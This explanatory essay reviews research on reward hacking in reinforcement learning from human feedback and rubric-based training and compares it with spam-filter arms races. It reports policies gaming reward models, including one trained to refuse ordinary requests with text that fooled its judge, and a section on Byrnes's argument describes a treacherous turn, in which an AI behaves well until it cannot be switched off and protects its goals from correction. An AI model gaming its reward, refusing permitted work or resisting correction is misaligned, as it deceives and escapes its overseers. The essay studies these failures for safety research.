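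*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared policies trained with a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end, when it scored 0.316. But a panel of stronger models continued to reject some of the criteria the stronger judge had newly credited.

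*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests for exploitation by having two judges score the policy every 20 steps and checking whether the gap between their scores grows. A gap alone isn't enough to prove exploitation because one judge may be more generous, but a constant difference in generosity can't make the gap grow.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that weak judges err mostly by accepting too much. One weak judge's error rate on science criteria was 19.8% for wrong acceptances and 4.4% for wrong rejections. With a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% during training. This share did not show the same rise with a strong judge, but other judges who compared whole answers without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge applied the rubric fairly well, but the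 rubric left out much of what makes an answer good.

Researchers can also plant a known bias in a judge and see when policies trained against it begin to exploit the bias, as *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. *Checking the Checkers* gives results for eight planted biases. Policies began to exploit six of them after between 68 and 478 training steps and never exploited the other two, so policies don't learn to exploit every error, at least not quickly. They took longer to exploit biases that were less related to the task.

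### When the gold judge is fooled too

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design of Gao and colleagues' experiment with language models. GPT-OSS-120B, the gold judge, labelled data for training smaller judges, which then scored the policies' answers from 0 to 9. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps with at least 1,024 answers per step, so a policy could receive over 1.2 million scores, far more feedback than Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers usually needed to get past a filter.

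Most of the policies trained with judges that gave a score immediately eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but none of the four sizes prevented the fall. Adding a KL penalty or giving the judge a rubric written by the gold judge didn't prevent it either.

Other judges were trained on the gold judge's reasoning and reasoned at length before giving a score. When an AI was trained against these judges, its gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed test data did not predict this difference. The largest judge without reasoning had a higher agreement score (87.8) than the smaller of the two main reasoning judges (85.9).

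The rising gold score was misleading. When the researchers read the answers, they found that one policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that led the judge to rate the refusal as correct. It did this in all 100 examples they inspected. The gold judge still gave these answers high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to warn against the trick.

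The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 chose this policy's answers over the baseline model's 89.6% of the time, which placed a small model above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. The policy scored a lower 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, and policies trained from two other starting models scored lower on the benchmark than this one.

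## Does retraining the reward model keep up?

Developers can respond to overoptimisation by retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers. Researchers call this iterated RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each round has four steps:

1. Sample pairs of answers from the current policy.
2. Ask people, or a model standing in for them, which answer in each pair is better.
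3. Fit a reward model to the new judgements, with or without the old ones.
4. Train the policy against the new reward model.

Wolf and colleagues credit the first use of this method to Bai and colleagues (2022), whose reward models were unreliable for high-scoring answers because their training data included too few such answers. A policy that has already improved writes more good answers, so each round supplies some of the missing comparisons.

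### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf and colleagues tested how well the loop limits overoptimisation. They used a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model replaced people. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared answers to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every version of the experiment with eight random seeds, and one with four.

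In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at that distance. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score shrank with each round, but for most versions the gains levelled off after the third. Every version still had a little overoptimisation after four rounds.

Average scores overstate how completely retraining repaired the reward model. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full range of scores that the two models gave to answers on 2,000 unseen instructions. In every round, the scores diverged again once the policy had moved far enough, and they diverged fastest in the first round. An average can hide disagreement about the few highest-scoring answers, which training reinforces most.

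The test was hard because the KL penalty coefficient was only 0.0001. If training balanced reward and penalty perfectly, a reward 0.001 higher would multiply an answer's odds by e^10, or about 22,000. Developers who use a stronger penalty or stop training earlier would probably see less overoptimisation in each round.

The same arithmetic shows why more rounds may not remove the rest. If two answers start out equally likely and a refit changes the gap in their rewards from +0.001 to −0.001, the odds could swing from 22,000 to 1 in favour of the first answer to 22,000 to 1 against it. The convergence proof by Perdomo and colleagues requires small changes in the model to cause only small changes in the data, and Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that policy training generally breaks this condition.

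### Keeping the old comparisons

By the fourth round, a developer has four sets of comparisons and has to decide which to use. Wolf and colleagues tried the latest set alone, all four together, and a sample from all four that was no larger than one set. Using all four sets in full worked best, and its advantage was clearest at KL divergences between 50 and 200.

Pooling old and new comparisons should help prevent the cycling seen in the spam experiments. Once a policy drops a trick that the judge marks down, only the older comparisons contain evidence against that trick.

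Old data also do less harm here than in a spam filter, where they dilute the evidence of new tricks. A judge with fixed standards who prefers answer A to answer B in the first round will still prefer A in the fourth. The main drawback of pooling is the added computing time, because the training set grows with every round.

The experiment doesn't show that pooling helped for this reason, though. Reward models fitted only to the latest comparisons also did much better in the fourth round than in the first, and Wolf and colleagues report no cycling. Models fitted to the fixed-size sample, which included comparisons from every round, did only slightly better than those fitted to the latest set. Most of pooling's advantage therefore probably came from having 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. Gao and colleagues had already found that more comparisons reduce overoptimisation.

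Another way to keep old information is to combine the reward models from all rounds. With small reward models, averaging their scores worked no better than using only the newest model. With larger ones, taking either the average or the lowest score did almost as well as pooling did by the fourth round.

### Starting again from the original policy

Refitting the reward model doesn't undo what the policy has already learned. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by discarding the trained policy after each round and starting again from the original one. They still used the discarded policy to generate the answers for the next set of comparisons.

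Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover. After overoptimising again in the second round, they had average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the long training, which had made the answers less varied. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy sometimes gives, so if a policy nearly always gives the same bad answer, there are few better ones to reinforce.

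They also tried a compromise, starting each round from a mix of the previous round's initial and final policy weights. This improved the average result from round to round but couldn't fix the worst runs. Resetting is safer, but it discards useful training along with the bad behavior, which limits how far the policy can improve.

### When the judge can be fooled

Wolf and colleagues' experiment treats the gold model's verdict as the truth. People make mistakes, and we can separate their mistakes from the reward model's:

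rater's score = true quality + rater's error

reward model's score = rater's score + fitting error

New comparisons reduce the fitting error, which is the gap between the reward model's scores and the raters' judgements, but they don't correct the raters' own mistakes. Suppose raters like answers with citations and rarely check them. The policy learns to invent citations, the raters prefer those answers, and retraining on their comparisons keeps the reward for citations high. The fitting error shrinks with each round while the answers get worse.

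Liu and colleagues' gold judge rewarded unjustified refusals, so this problem is real, though a fixed gold model can't reveal it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that policies and their evaluators often end up with the same blind spots when they adapt to each other. Retraining needs a source of judgements that the policy can't easily fool.

### Why DeepSeek avoided learned rewards

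In 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, R1-Zero, without any learned reward. It used rules to check whether each final answer was correct and whether the model had used the required format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the project, quotes DeepSeek's explanation that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training.

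DeepSeek's researchers argued against process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning instead of only the result, partly because they would have needed a pipeline to keep retraining the model. They considered hacking inevitable with a learned model of this kind. They also found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning, or to judge whether one was correct.

Rules work only for tasks with checkable answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that also covers later models, DeepSeek went back to neural reward models for the last stage of training the full R1, which had to handle all kinds of requests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this led to reward hacking of the model that scored helpfulness, a problem DeepSeek had avoided with R1-Zero, and that such hacking can worsen performance on complex reasoning.

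Rule-based rewards didn't end reward hacking either. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave language models tasks that involved using tools and recorded how often they exploited a flaw instead of doing the work. R1-Zero did so in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which was built on the same base model with much less emphasis on reinforcement learning. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but models from three other companies differed in the same direction.

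DeepSeek's researchers have continued to work on learned rewards with DeepSeek-GRM, from later in 2025, one of several reward models that write out a critique or a list of criteria before giving a score. Li, Song and colleagues note in *CARE* (2026) that writing a critique for every answer takes a lot of time. Other developers combine learned and rule-based rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes StitchCUDA, which scores a program against a rubric and also runs it, so code that only looks right gets no reward. For tasks without such a check, developers still need a learned scorer, and researchers have looked for faster ways to keep one up to date.

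### Training a reward model on attacks

Developers can search for a reward model's errors before a policy finds them, as Li, Vorobeychik and Chen did for spam filters with their simulated spammer. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues trained a language model to write bad answers that get high scores.

The difficulty is knowing which answers are bad without asking people. They used a second reward model for this. If the target model scores an answer highly and the second model thinks it is terrible, the answer is probably bad. As long as the target's score is above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt, the attacker's reward is

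target's score − λ × second model's score

With λ = 10, the attacker gets a reward of −9 for an answer that both models score at 1, and 21 for an answer that the target scores at 1 and the second model scores at −2. The large λ matters because two models can also give a good answer different scores. When Bukharin and colleagues weighted both scores equally, the attack's success rate fell from 93% to 16%.

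Each round of their method goes as follows:

1. Train the attacker against the current reward model.
2. Keep the answers that score above average with the target but on which the two models disagree unusually strongly.
3. Pair each one with a good ordinary answer, and label the ordinary answer as better.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons and fit a new reward model from scratch.

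The attack exposed weaknesses in three of the best reward models then available. One gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Human judges confirmed 79% to 100% of the attacks, depending on the model.

Policies trained against the retrained reward models stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against ordinary ones. Peak quality hardly rose in the simulated experiment, so the main benefit was that quality took longer to fall. The whole process took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. On a standard benchmark, the retrained reward model scored 84.0% and the ordinary one 83.3%, a small difference given how much longer policies stayed above their starting point with the retrained model.

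Bukharin and colleagues then attacked the retrained models again, and after two rounds the attack no longer worked. This is encouraging, but they used the same kind of attack that had produced the training examples. That attack can't find errors that both reward models share, and a different method might find errors that this one misses. They also found that adding many more than 1,000 attack pairs made policies worse, and they thought this was because the attacks were too similar to each other.

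A second study supports the main result. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), policies trained with adversarially trained reward models stayed closer to their starting point, and a language model judge preferred their answers. Strengthening the adversarial training from medium to high did not significantly change the judge's preferences.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) left the reward model unchanged and trained a separate auditor. One policy searches for answers that exploit the reward model, and the auditor learns to recognise them from the reward model's internal activity. A policy that learned to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, although it got no direct reward for flattery. An auditor trained on one kind of task helped suppress exploits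 on others. If exploits have this much in common, a defender may not need an example of each one.

### Updating both models at every step

Wolf and colleagues' policies trained for thousands of steps against each reward model. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, instead adjusted the reward model at every step, which leaves the policy much less time to exploit any one version. They trained small models on mathematics problems with known answers:

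1. The policy writes 16 solutions to a problem. The reward model scores them with the correct answer in view, and the policy trains on those scores.
2. A rule-based checker picks out a solution that it accepts as correct.
3. Another language model rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the checker confirms that it is wrong.
4. The reward model trains to give the correct solution a higher score than the wrong one.

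The checker makes many mistakes, but the solutions it accepts are usually correct. In a preliminary test, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were right, but it also rejected 204 correct solutions, often because their format was unusual. Step 2 uses only the solutions it accepts, while Step 3 relies on its rejections, which are less reliable, although in that step the language model has been asked to introduce an error.

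The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Fixed reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

Training with the fixed reward model made both policies much worse than before. The damage to Qwen may be greater than reported, because the five scores Hong and colleagues list for it average 29.2%, not the 38.9% they give. During that run, the reward climbed to nearly 1.0, the maximum, as accuracy collapsed. When the reward model was updated, the reward stayed at around 0.5.

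On a test of reward models, the fixed model had an accuracy of 89.4%, and the updated one stayed at around 89.7% throughout training. Only one of them led to collapse, a difference the test did not detect.

The updates prevented the collapse, but they improved on the checker alone by only half a point. For mathematics, a developer could therefore use just the checker and get almost the same result. The updates also depended on the checker to find correct solutions. Essays and advice have no such checker, so the method would need another source of reliable labels for them. Hong and colleagues report no separate attack on the updated reward model.

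### Rewriting the rubric during training

Developers who score answers with a rubric can revise the criteria without refitting a model. Shao, Asai and colleagues did this in *DR Tulu* (2025) while training an 8-billion-parameter model to write research reports from web searches. At each training step, a language model reads several reports on the same question and proposes new criteria. Positive criteria reward useful information that the old rubric missed, and negative ones penalise bad habits. For instance, the model being trained can raise its citation score by copying passages word for word from its sources, and a new criterion can penalise this.

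Models trained with these evolving rubrics wrote reports that scored up to 2 points higher, on average over three benchmarks, than those from models trained with the initial rubrics alone, and the gap widened during training. The initial rubrics, which came from a web search, still improved the model, so there was no collapse for the evolving rubrics to prevent. Shao and colleagues attribute the widening gap to new knowledge that the model found, so the result is weak evidence about reward hacking.

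To keep the rubric short, their system removes any added criterion on which all the reports get the same score. This could bring back the cycling seen in spam. Once a penalty for copying has stopped all copying, every report gets the same score on it, and the system drops it. The policy could then start copying again until the language model detected it and proposed a new penalty. SpamAssassin's developers may have made a similar mistake when they stopped maintaining rules for spam that had become rare. *AMARIS* (2026) describes a system that guards against this by keeping a memory of past failures and applying a stronger penalty if a trick returns.

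Li, Song and colleagues compare the highest-scoring answer, where an exploit is most likely to appear, with a good reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote before training. If the top answer meets a criterion only through a trick, a judge rewrites the criterion or adds one that forbids the trick. Otherwise, the judge turns the most important difference in quality between the two answers into a sharper criterion.

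In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, and the rubric asked only whether the answer was a script. The policy answered with Python code. The judge added a criterion saying that the script must be for a broadcast and not a computer program. Breaking such a rule costs the answer its whole reward:

reward = share of criteria met × (0 if the answer breaks an anti-trick rule, otherwise 1)

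The second factor reduces the score to 0 for an answer that meets nine of ten criteria but breaks the new rule, which would otherwise get 0.9.

One experiment trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and used Gemini 3 Pro to compare its answers with GPT-4.1's. With a fixed rubric, its win rate peaked after about 100 training steps and then declined. Adding two general rules against tricks delayed the decline until about step 220. With the full method, the win rate was still rising at step 300 and reached 47%.

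Revising a rubric can also do harm if the judge can't tell which answers are cheating. Human reviewers agreed with 99% of the judge's decisions about cheating when the judge had the reference answer, but only 67% when it didn't. Without the reference, the version of the method that only repaired exploits did worse than the fixed rubric on two of three benchmarks. The method therefore depends on a stronger model to write a good answer first, which may not be possible for the hardest tasks.

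The training was also short, at 300 steps. The policy saw each prompt only about three times, and a revised rubric took effect the next time its prompt came up, so for most prompts the revisions could affect training only twice. The run could end before the policy found a trick as slow to learn as the one in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

Other researchers try to make rubrics harder to exploit without revising them so often to keep up with the policy. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to find and repair flawed criteria before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out some criteria at random at every training step, so the policy can't tune its answers to one fixed list. Developers could combine either method with later revisions to the rubric.

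### Has anyone attacked the updated scorers?

The new methods all did better than a fixed scorer, but the studies tested the updated scorers in different ways.

| Study | Source of the corrections | Result compared with a fixed scorer | Later attack on the updated scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bukharin and colleagues | Disagreement between two reward models | Training stayed useful for 2–3 times as many steps | The same attack, which failed after two rounds |
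| Hong and colleagues | Rule-based checker | About 18 points higher or more | None reported |
| Shao and colleagues | Language model comparing answers and their sources | Up to 2 points higher | None in the main experiments |
| Li, Song and colleagues | Comparison with a GPT-4.1 answer | Still improving at step 300 instead of declining after step 100 | None in the main experiments |

The policy in training tests the reward model to some extent, since it exploits any error it finds. But it can easily miss errors that a determined attacker would find. In a simulated experiment, Bukharin and colleagues trained an ordinary policy for three times as long as was best for quality, and only 8% of its answers fooled the reward model, while their dedicated attacker succeeded 99% of the time.

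A stricter test would freeze the updated scorer and train a new policy against it from scratch, for longer and with a different method. An independent judge could then check whether the answers had improved. This test would matter most to developers who want to reuse the scorer for their next model, because that model may exploit errors that the current policy did not.

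## How far does the comparison with spam carry?

People who disagree about learned rewards sometimes argue about spam filters. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes predicts that future AI systems will learn mainly by reinforcement learning and much less by imitating human text. He thinks nobody yet knows what reward would make such a system safe.

A commenter on the post was more hopeful about learned rewards. The commenter argued that judging an answer is often easier than producing one, and that the judge can be as capable as the system it judges, because developers already build reward models from language models. The commenter also thought that learned classifiers had a good record, since it's hard to write spam that gets past a filter and hard to jailbreak a chatbot.

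The record of spam filtering is weaker evidence than it seems that retraining can protect a learned reward function. Email has stayed usable partly because providers also judge the sender and because bulk spam earns so little. Chatbot developers also supplement their classifiers with bounties and monitoring, and DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rule-based rewards because it expected a learned reward to be hacked.

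### Failures that nobody can fix afterwards

Byrnes replied that people had built all of these classifiers through what he calls "the usual agent debugging loop". He describes the loop in an earlier essay, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*:

1. Train the system and see what it does.
2. If it does something you didn't want, turn it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again.

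Microsoft improved Hotmail's filter in much the same way, and every failure was a nuisance that someone could see and repair.

Byrnes expects the loop to work for some time and then fail badly. Just as a person who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch, an AI system that plans well enough could allow for the chance that its developers will correct it. If it has a goal they wouldn't approve of, its best plan may be to behave well until they can no longer switch it off. Researchers call this a treacherous turn. The developers would discover the failure only when they could no longer carry out step 2.

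More training data wouldn't necessarily help, because rewarding good behaviour also rewards avoiding detection. In an invented example, a system has 100 habits, of which 60 are helpful, 35 are openly bad, and 5 look helpful but would turn harmful given the opportunity. A judge with a zero error rate on visible behaviour removes the 35 bad habits and leaves the other 65. The 5 dangerous habits then make up 7.7% of the total, up from 5%.

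The earlier essay applies the debugging argument to a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning. They suggested using a neural network to turn a user's goal into a reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user would then report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward to correct any mistakes.

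User feedback is a form of retraining in which the user is the labeller. Byrnes points out that a system could raise a user's step count by attaching their fitness tracker to a paint shaker. An unhappy user could correct that, but a more capable system might get more reward by forcing the user to exercise and preventing them from changing its goal. Feedback corrects mistakes only while the user is free to give it and the system still responds to it.

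Byrnes's argument depends on how strongly training optimizes for the reward. He thinks human feedback works for current chatbots because it changes them only slightly. In his partly made-up example, a model's chance of proving a difficult theorem is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after it has learned to imitate text, 1% after training on human feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Imitation multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷ and human feedback only by 10. If a reward model has to build up nearly all of a system's abilities, training will put much more pressure on the reward model's errors.

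Today's reward models usually fail in a less frightening way. A chatbot trained too hard against one may produce gibberish, which is useless but easy to notice. Byrnes thinks this happens because current reinforcement learning isn't good enough to build a competent agent around a mistaken reward. He expects a better algorithm to produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal skilfully.

So his case against the spam comparison rests largely on a prediction about systems that did not exist when he wrote. He agreed that the chatbots of the time were mostly not scheming, and said their good behaviour was some evidence in their favour. But he warned this could change as developers relied more on reinforcement learning, and cited reports that newer reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier ones.

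An optimist can reply that AI systems will probably attempt deception before they're good at it. Developers would catch and penalise the clumsy attempts, and might end up with a system that is honest in general. But the system might instead learn from the same penalties to deceive more carefully. The record of spam filtering doesn't show which is more likely. Spammers learned to hide better from filters, but they already wanted to deceive, and it isn't known whether training would give an AI system that aim.

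### Is judging easier than producing?

Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute, though solving it may take an hour. If most tasks were easier to check than to do, a reward model would have an advantage over the policy it scores.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives some evidence that this advantage matters in training. The paper examines why developers usually get better results by fitting a reward model to a set of comparisons and training the policy on its scores than by training the policy directly on the comparisons. This is puzzling because the reward model can't contain any information about people's preferences that the comparisons lack.

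The experiment trained small language models to summarise posts. In the direct method, the policy learned from people's comparisons of summaries. In the two-stage method, a reward model learned from the same comparisons and ranked 25 new summaries of each post. The policy then learned from the best and worst of them. Both methods used the same loss function, starting model and number of training steps. GPT-4o then compared the models' summaries with summaries written by people.

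| Training method | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning from comparisons | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Directly on the comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Through a reward model | 56.1% | 60.8% |

Training the smaller model directly for twice as long raised its win rate only to 52.2%, so extra training doesn't explain the difference.

The paper's explanation is that a good summary is simpler to recognise than to write. A limited set of comparisons may be enough to learn the simple rule for judging summaries but not the more complicated skill of writing them. The second stage is limited to policies that do well under some simple rule, which excludes many bad ones. The paper also proves that, under idealised assumptions, the two methods give equally good policies if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of judgements.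 It presents its explanation as the one with the least evidence against it, and doesn't claim to have ruled out other explanations.

This shows that a judge can help a policy learn from little data, which supports the reader's first point, but the judge might still fail against a policy that exploits it. Picking the best of 25 summaries is mild selection, with a KL divergence of 2.3, whereas Gao and colleagues picked from as many as 60,000 answers.

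A judgment can also be easy to make and still be wrong. In one experiment with human feedback, people rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball, and the hand learned to look as if it were grasping the ball. Whereas a sudoku solution can be checked against the rules, these people could judge the hand only by how it looked, and the appearance of a grasp was easier to produce than a real one.

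Some properties of a system can't be judged from any answer it gives. Byrnes's example is whether it would copy itself onto the internet if it had the chance. If it has never had the chance, its answers may contain no evidence either way. Byrnes recommends that developers set up a fake opportunity and watch what happens, but he regards this as only a sanity check because a capable system might recognise the test.

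He also doubts that checking a small sample of a system's work would always save effort. Suppose an AI system has spent six months building a company. A supervisor who looks at one decision doesn't know what the system has learned about the customers, the staff or earlier failures, and might have to repeat most of the six months' work to judge it properly. A spam filter rarely has this problem, because it can usually classify a message without the spammer's history.

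The reader's second point was that the judge can be as capable as the policy. Byrnes replied that if the policy can plan and reason towards a bad end, an equally capable judge would have to plan and reason towards a good one. Developers would then need a trustworthy advanced AI system before they could train one. This objection is strongest if the judge has to match all of the policy's abilities. If a weaker judge can reliably check the parts that matter, developers may not need such a system first, though someone still has to show which parts those are.

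Making the judge as capable as the policy wouldn't guarantee safety. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person, learned by playing against itself, so it always practised against an opponent of equal strength. A team that included Adam Gleave, of the research organisation FAR AI, trained another program to find its weaknesses. Trained with less than 14% of the computing power used for KataGo, that program beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97% of games. A judge can therefore be much stronger than the policy overall and still have a weakness that the policy can find.

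### Does a retrained reward model need to be robust?

Gleave concluded from results like this that many plans for making AI safe were at risk, because they use one learned system to train or check another. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, disagreed in a 2023 discussion with him, arguing that a reward model doesn't have to withstand every possible attack if developers keep retraining it. In his view, it only needs to be accurate, on average, for the answers the current policy gives.

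In the retraining loop, human judges give low ratings to answers that exploit an error in the reward model, so the policy can train a little further with each new reward model before it starts exploiting another error. The finished product is the policy, so it doesn't matter if the last reward model would still fail on answers that the policy never gives.

In Greenblatt's view, a weak reward model therefore requires extra human comparisons but is not a danger in itself. He expected this to be manageable, because larger models seemed to need fewer comparisons and companies had strong commercial reasons to reduce the number further. He also thought the KL penalty was a major reason the policy stayed away from errors.

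Gleave agreed with part of this but thought the number of corrections needed could be enormous. As an invented example, suppose ten stylistic tricks can each fool a reward model, alone or in any combination, so there are 1,023 ways to fool it. Ten corrections are enough if each one teaches the reward model to ignore a trick wherever it appears. But if each correction covers only the exact combination that the judges saw, developers need 1,023, and every new trick roughly doubles that number. Gleave said that with so many corrections to make, developers might as well drop the reward model and have people score the policy's answers directly.

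Gleave later accepted that when people can judge the answers themselves, the problem is mostly how many comparisons training needs. In the worst case he described, retraining never settles and the policy moves from one exploit to the next. He thought such a policy would be useless but probably not very dangerous, and he expected the method to work in practice with enough human data and some tuning.

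Spammers also rotated their tricks, but they made money from each one while it lasted. A policy that keeps switching exploits gains nothing that outlasts its training, and the developer is left with a bad product. Wolf and colleagues saw no such cycling in four rounds of retraining, although four rounds may be too few for it to appear.

The two still disagreed about three things. One was whether people could supply comparisons fast enough to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model. Gleave thought they might not, because he expected that training a system to outperform people would require much more reinforcement learning than teaching a chatbot to be polite, since a chatbot mostly needs to select from things it can already do. Greenblatt thought that developers could avoid this problem by collecting judgements throughout training, which they already did to some extent.

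Another question, which Gleave thought might be the most interesting, was what happens when a person can't tell whether an answer is good. The correction in Greenblatt's loop comes from the human judge, and Greenblatt said that people would have to withstand the AI's attempts to fool them. He regarded this as a separate problem from the reward model's robustness. But if developers give people AI assistants to help, the assistants can be fooled too. Gleave suggested that an assistant might learn to say "I don't know" when it sees a suspicious answer. That should be easier than judging the answer correctly, but recognising suspicious answers is also an unsolved problem.

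The third was side effects. Gleave worried that once training had rewarded bad behaviour, even briefly, the policy might contain some part that worked against its developers. Later penalties might remove that part or only make it harder to detect. Greenblatt saw no particular reason to expect lasting damage from a policy occasionally exploiting its reward model in training, and Gleave later said that the question wasn't central to his view and could go either way. Only the final policy matters if Greenblatt is right, but if Gleave is right, the order of events matters too, because correcting the reward model after the policy has exploited it may not undo the damage.

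Greenblatt also pointed to a method that trains a policy directly on comparisons, so there is no separate reward model to attack. Gleave suspected that this would only make the weakness harder to see. Later evidence supports this suspicion, since researchers found in 2024 that quality under such methods also rises and then falls.

Both of them were discussing mistakes that do little enough harm to be corrected afterwards. Greenblatt said he was assuming low stakes, where no single bad answer does great harm. For high stakes, he thought an always-correct reward model would be valuable because developers could use it to block dangerous outputs. His claim that retraining is enough therefore doesn't answer Byrnes, whose main concern is a failure that happens once.

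### Does a good agent look for the grader's mistakes?

AI safety researcher Alex Turner questions whether a trained AI system would be an adversary of its reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reward changes an agent but does not necessarily become the agent's goal.

His example is eating pizza with friends after work. The taste releases reward in your brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. You may become more inclined to go out for pizza or see those friends. It doesn't follow that you'll start to value the brain signal itself and look for the most direct way to produce it.

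Turner takes this as a reason not to build an agent that searches for whatever plan a grader will score highest. The grader would have to be right about every plan the agent could find, and no learned grader is that good. But an agent that cares about the task has no reason to search for the grader's mistakes, just as a student who came to enjoy history partly because of good marks doesn't look for essays that would fool the examiner. On this view, developers need a reward that is right often enough to shape a good agent, but they don't need the finished agent to be safe if it were to search for high scores.

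One reply is that the training algorithm searches even if the agent doesn't. The policies in Gao and colleagues' experiments exploited the reward model without needing to know that it existed. Even if Turner is right about what a trained agent cares about, that may do nothing to prevent the reward model from being exploited during training.

Developers can also follow Turner's advice only if they can avoid rewarding bad behaviour, and they don't know in advance where a learned reward is wrong. The student in the example may lose her interest in history if the examiner keeps giving top marks to empty essays.

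Byrnes accepts that an agent may not pursue its reward, but he thinks this creates a different problem. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug, even though it would feel good, because they don't want to become addicted. Some people with alcoholism take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, and so in effect edit their own reward. We admire this in people, but a developer might not want an AI system to protect its current goals from the reward meant to correct them.

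His later post, *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, stresses how much the reward still matters. If you train a program to play the board game Othello with the sign of the reward reversed, it becomes an expert at losing instead of winning. This tiny change to the code produces completely different skills. He and Turner can both be right, since a reward may strongly influence what an agent comes to want without being the thing it wants.

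Spammers fall on the other side of Turner's distinction. They want their mail delivered, so they study the filter that blocks it, and they would keep studying it even if it had only one flaw. If Turner is right, the spam record describes the training process better than it describes the AI system that training produces.

### Spammers and policies, point by point

The table compares a bulk spammer with a policy in training on six points. The last column shows whether the mail provider or the AI developer has the easier job.

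| | Spammer against a filter | Policy against a reward model | Who has the easier job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Each test needs a message and an account | Every answer gets an exact score | Mail provider |
| Visible failures | Recipients see missed spam | The developer can read every answer, but the harm may come later | Depends on the failure |
| Trustworthy labels | People usually know which mail they didn't want | People may prefer the worse answer | Mail provider |
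| Cost of one miss | Usually a few seconds | From a poor answer to lasting harm | Mail provider, if the stakes are high |
| Control of the adversary | None | The developer can reset, inspect and limit it | AI developer |
| Access to the scorer | Mostly through the mail it learns from | Little for a chatbot, possibly more for an agent with tools | Depends on the policy's tools |

The number of attempts matters because each one reveals something about the scorer. As *spam classification breaker*, a message to a Python mailing list, explains, a spammer who wants to beat your personal filter has to deduce your good words, not his own. He has to send you mail and work out which messages you looked at, which is expensive. In one case the good words included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", perhaps because the filter's owner had stayed at a Marriott hotel there for a conference. No stranger would guess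 that. (The message also describes a cheaper trick, which is to disguise the spam as a reply to something you posted on a public list and keep your subject line.)

The training program gives a policy a score for each answer, so the policy doesn't have to guess how the reward model rated it. It can receive a million scores in the time it takes people to label a few thousand answers. Each scored answer gives the policy more information about the reward model, but the reward model gets no new information about what people want until someone labels the answers. By contrast, a mail provider gets new labels from the people the spammer is trying to reach, so a larger campaign gives the filter more training data.

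The developer has one advantage over Hotmail, which couldn't make spammers wait while it trained a new filter. The developer can pause the policy after any number of steps, collect new comparisons and continue only when the reward model is ready.

Failures that have already happened are easier to find than missed spam. A mail provider learns about a missed message only if someone recognises it, but the developer has a complete record of what the policy wrote and can search it for every earlier use of a newly discovered trick. The refusals that fooled Liu and colleagues' gold judge were obvious once people read them. Failures that haven't happened yet, the kind that worry Byrnes, are harder to find because they aren't in the record.

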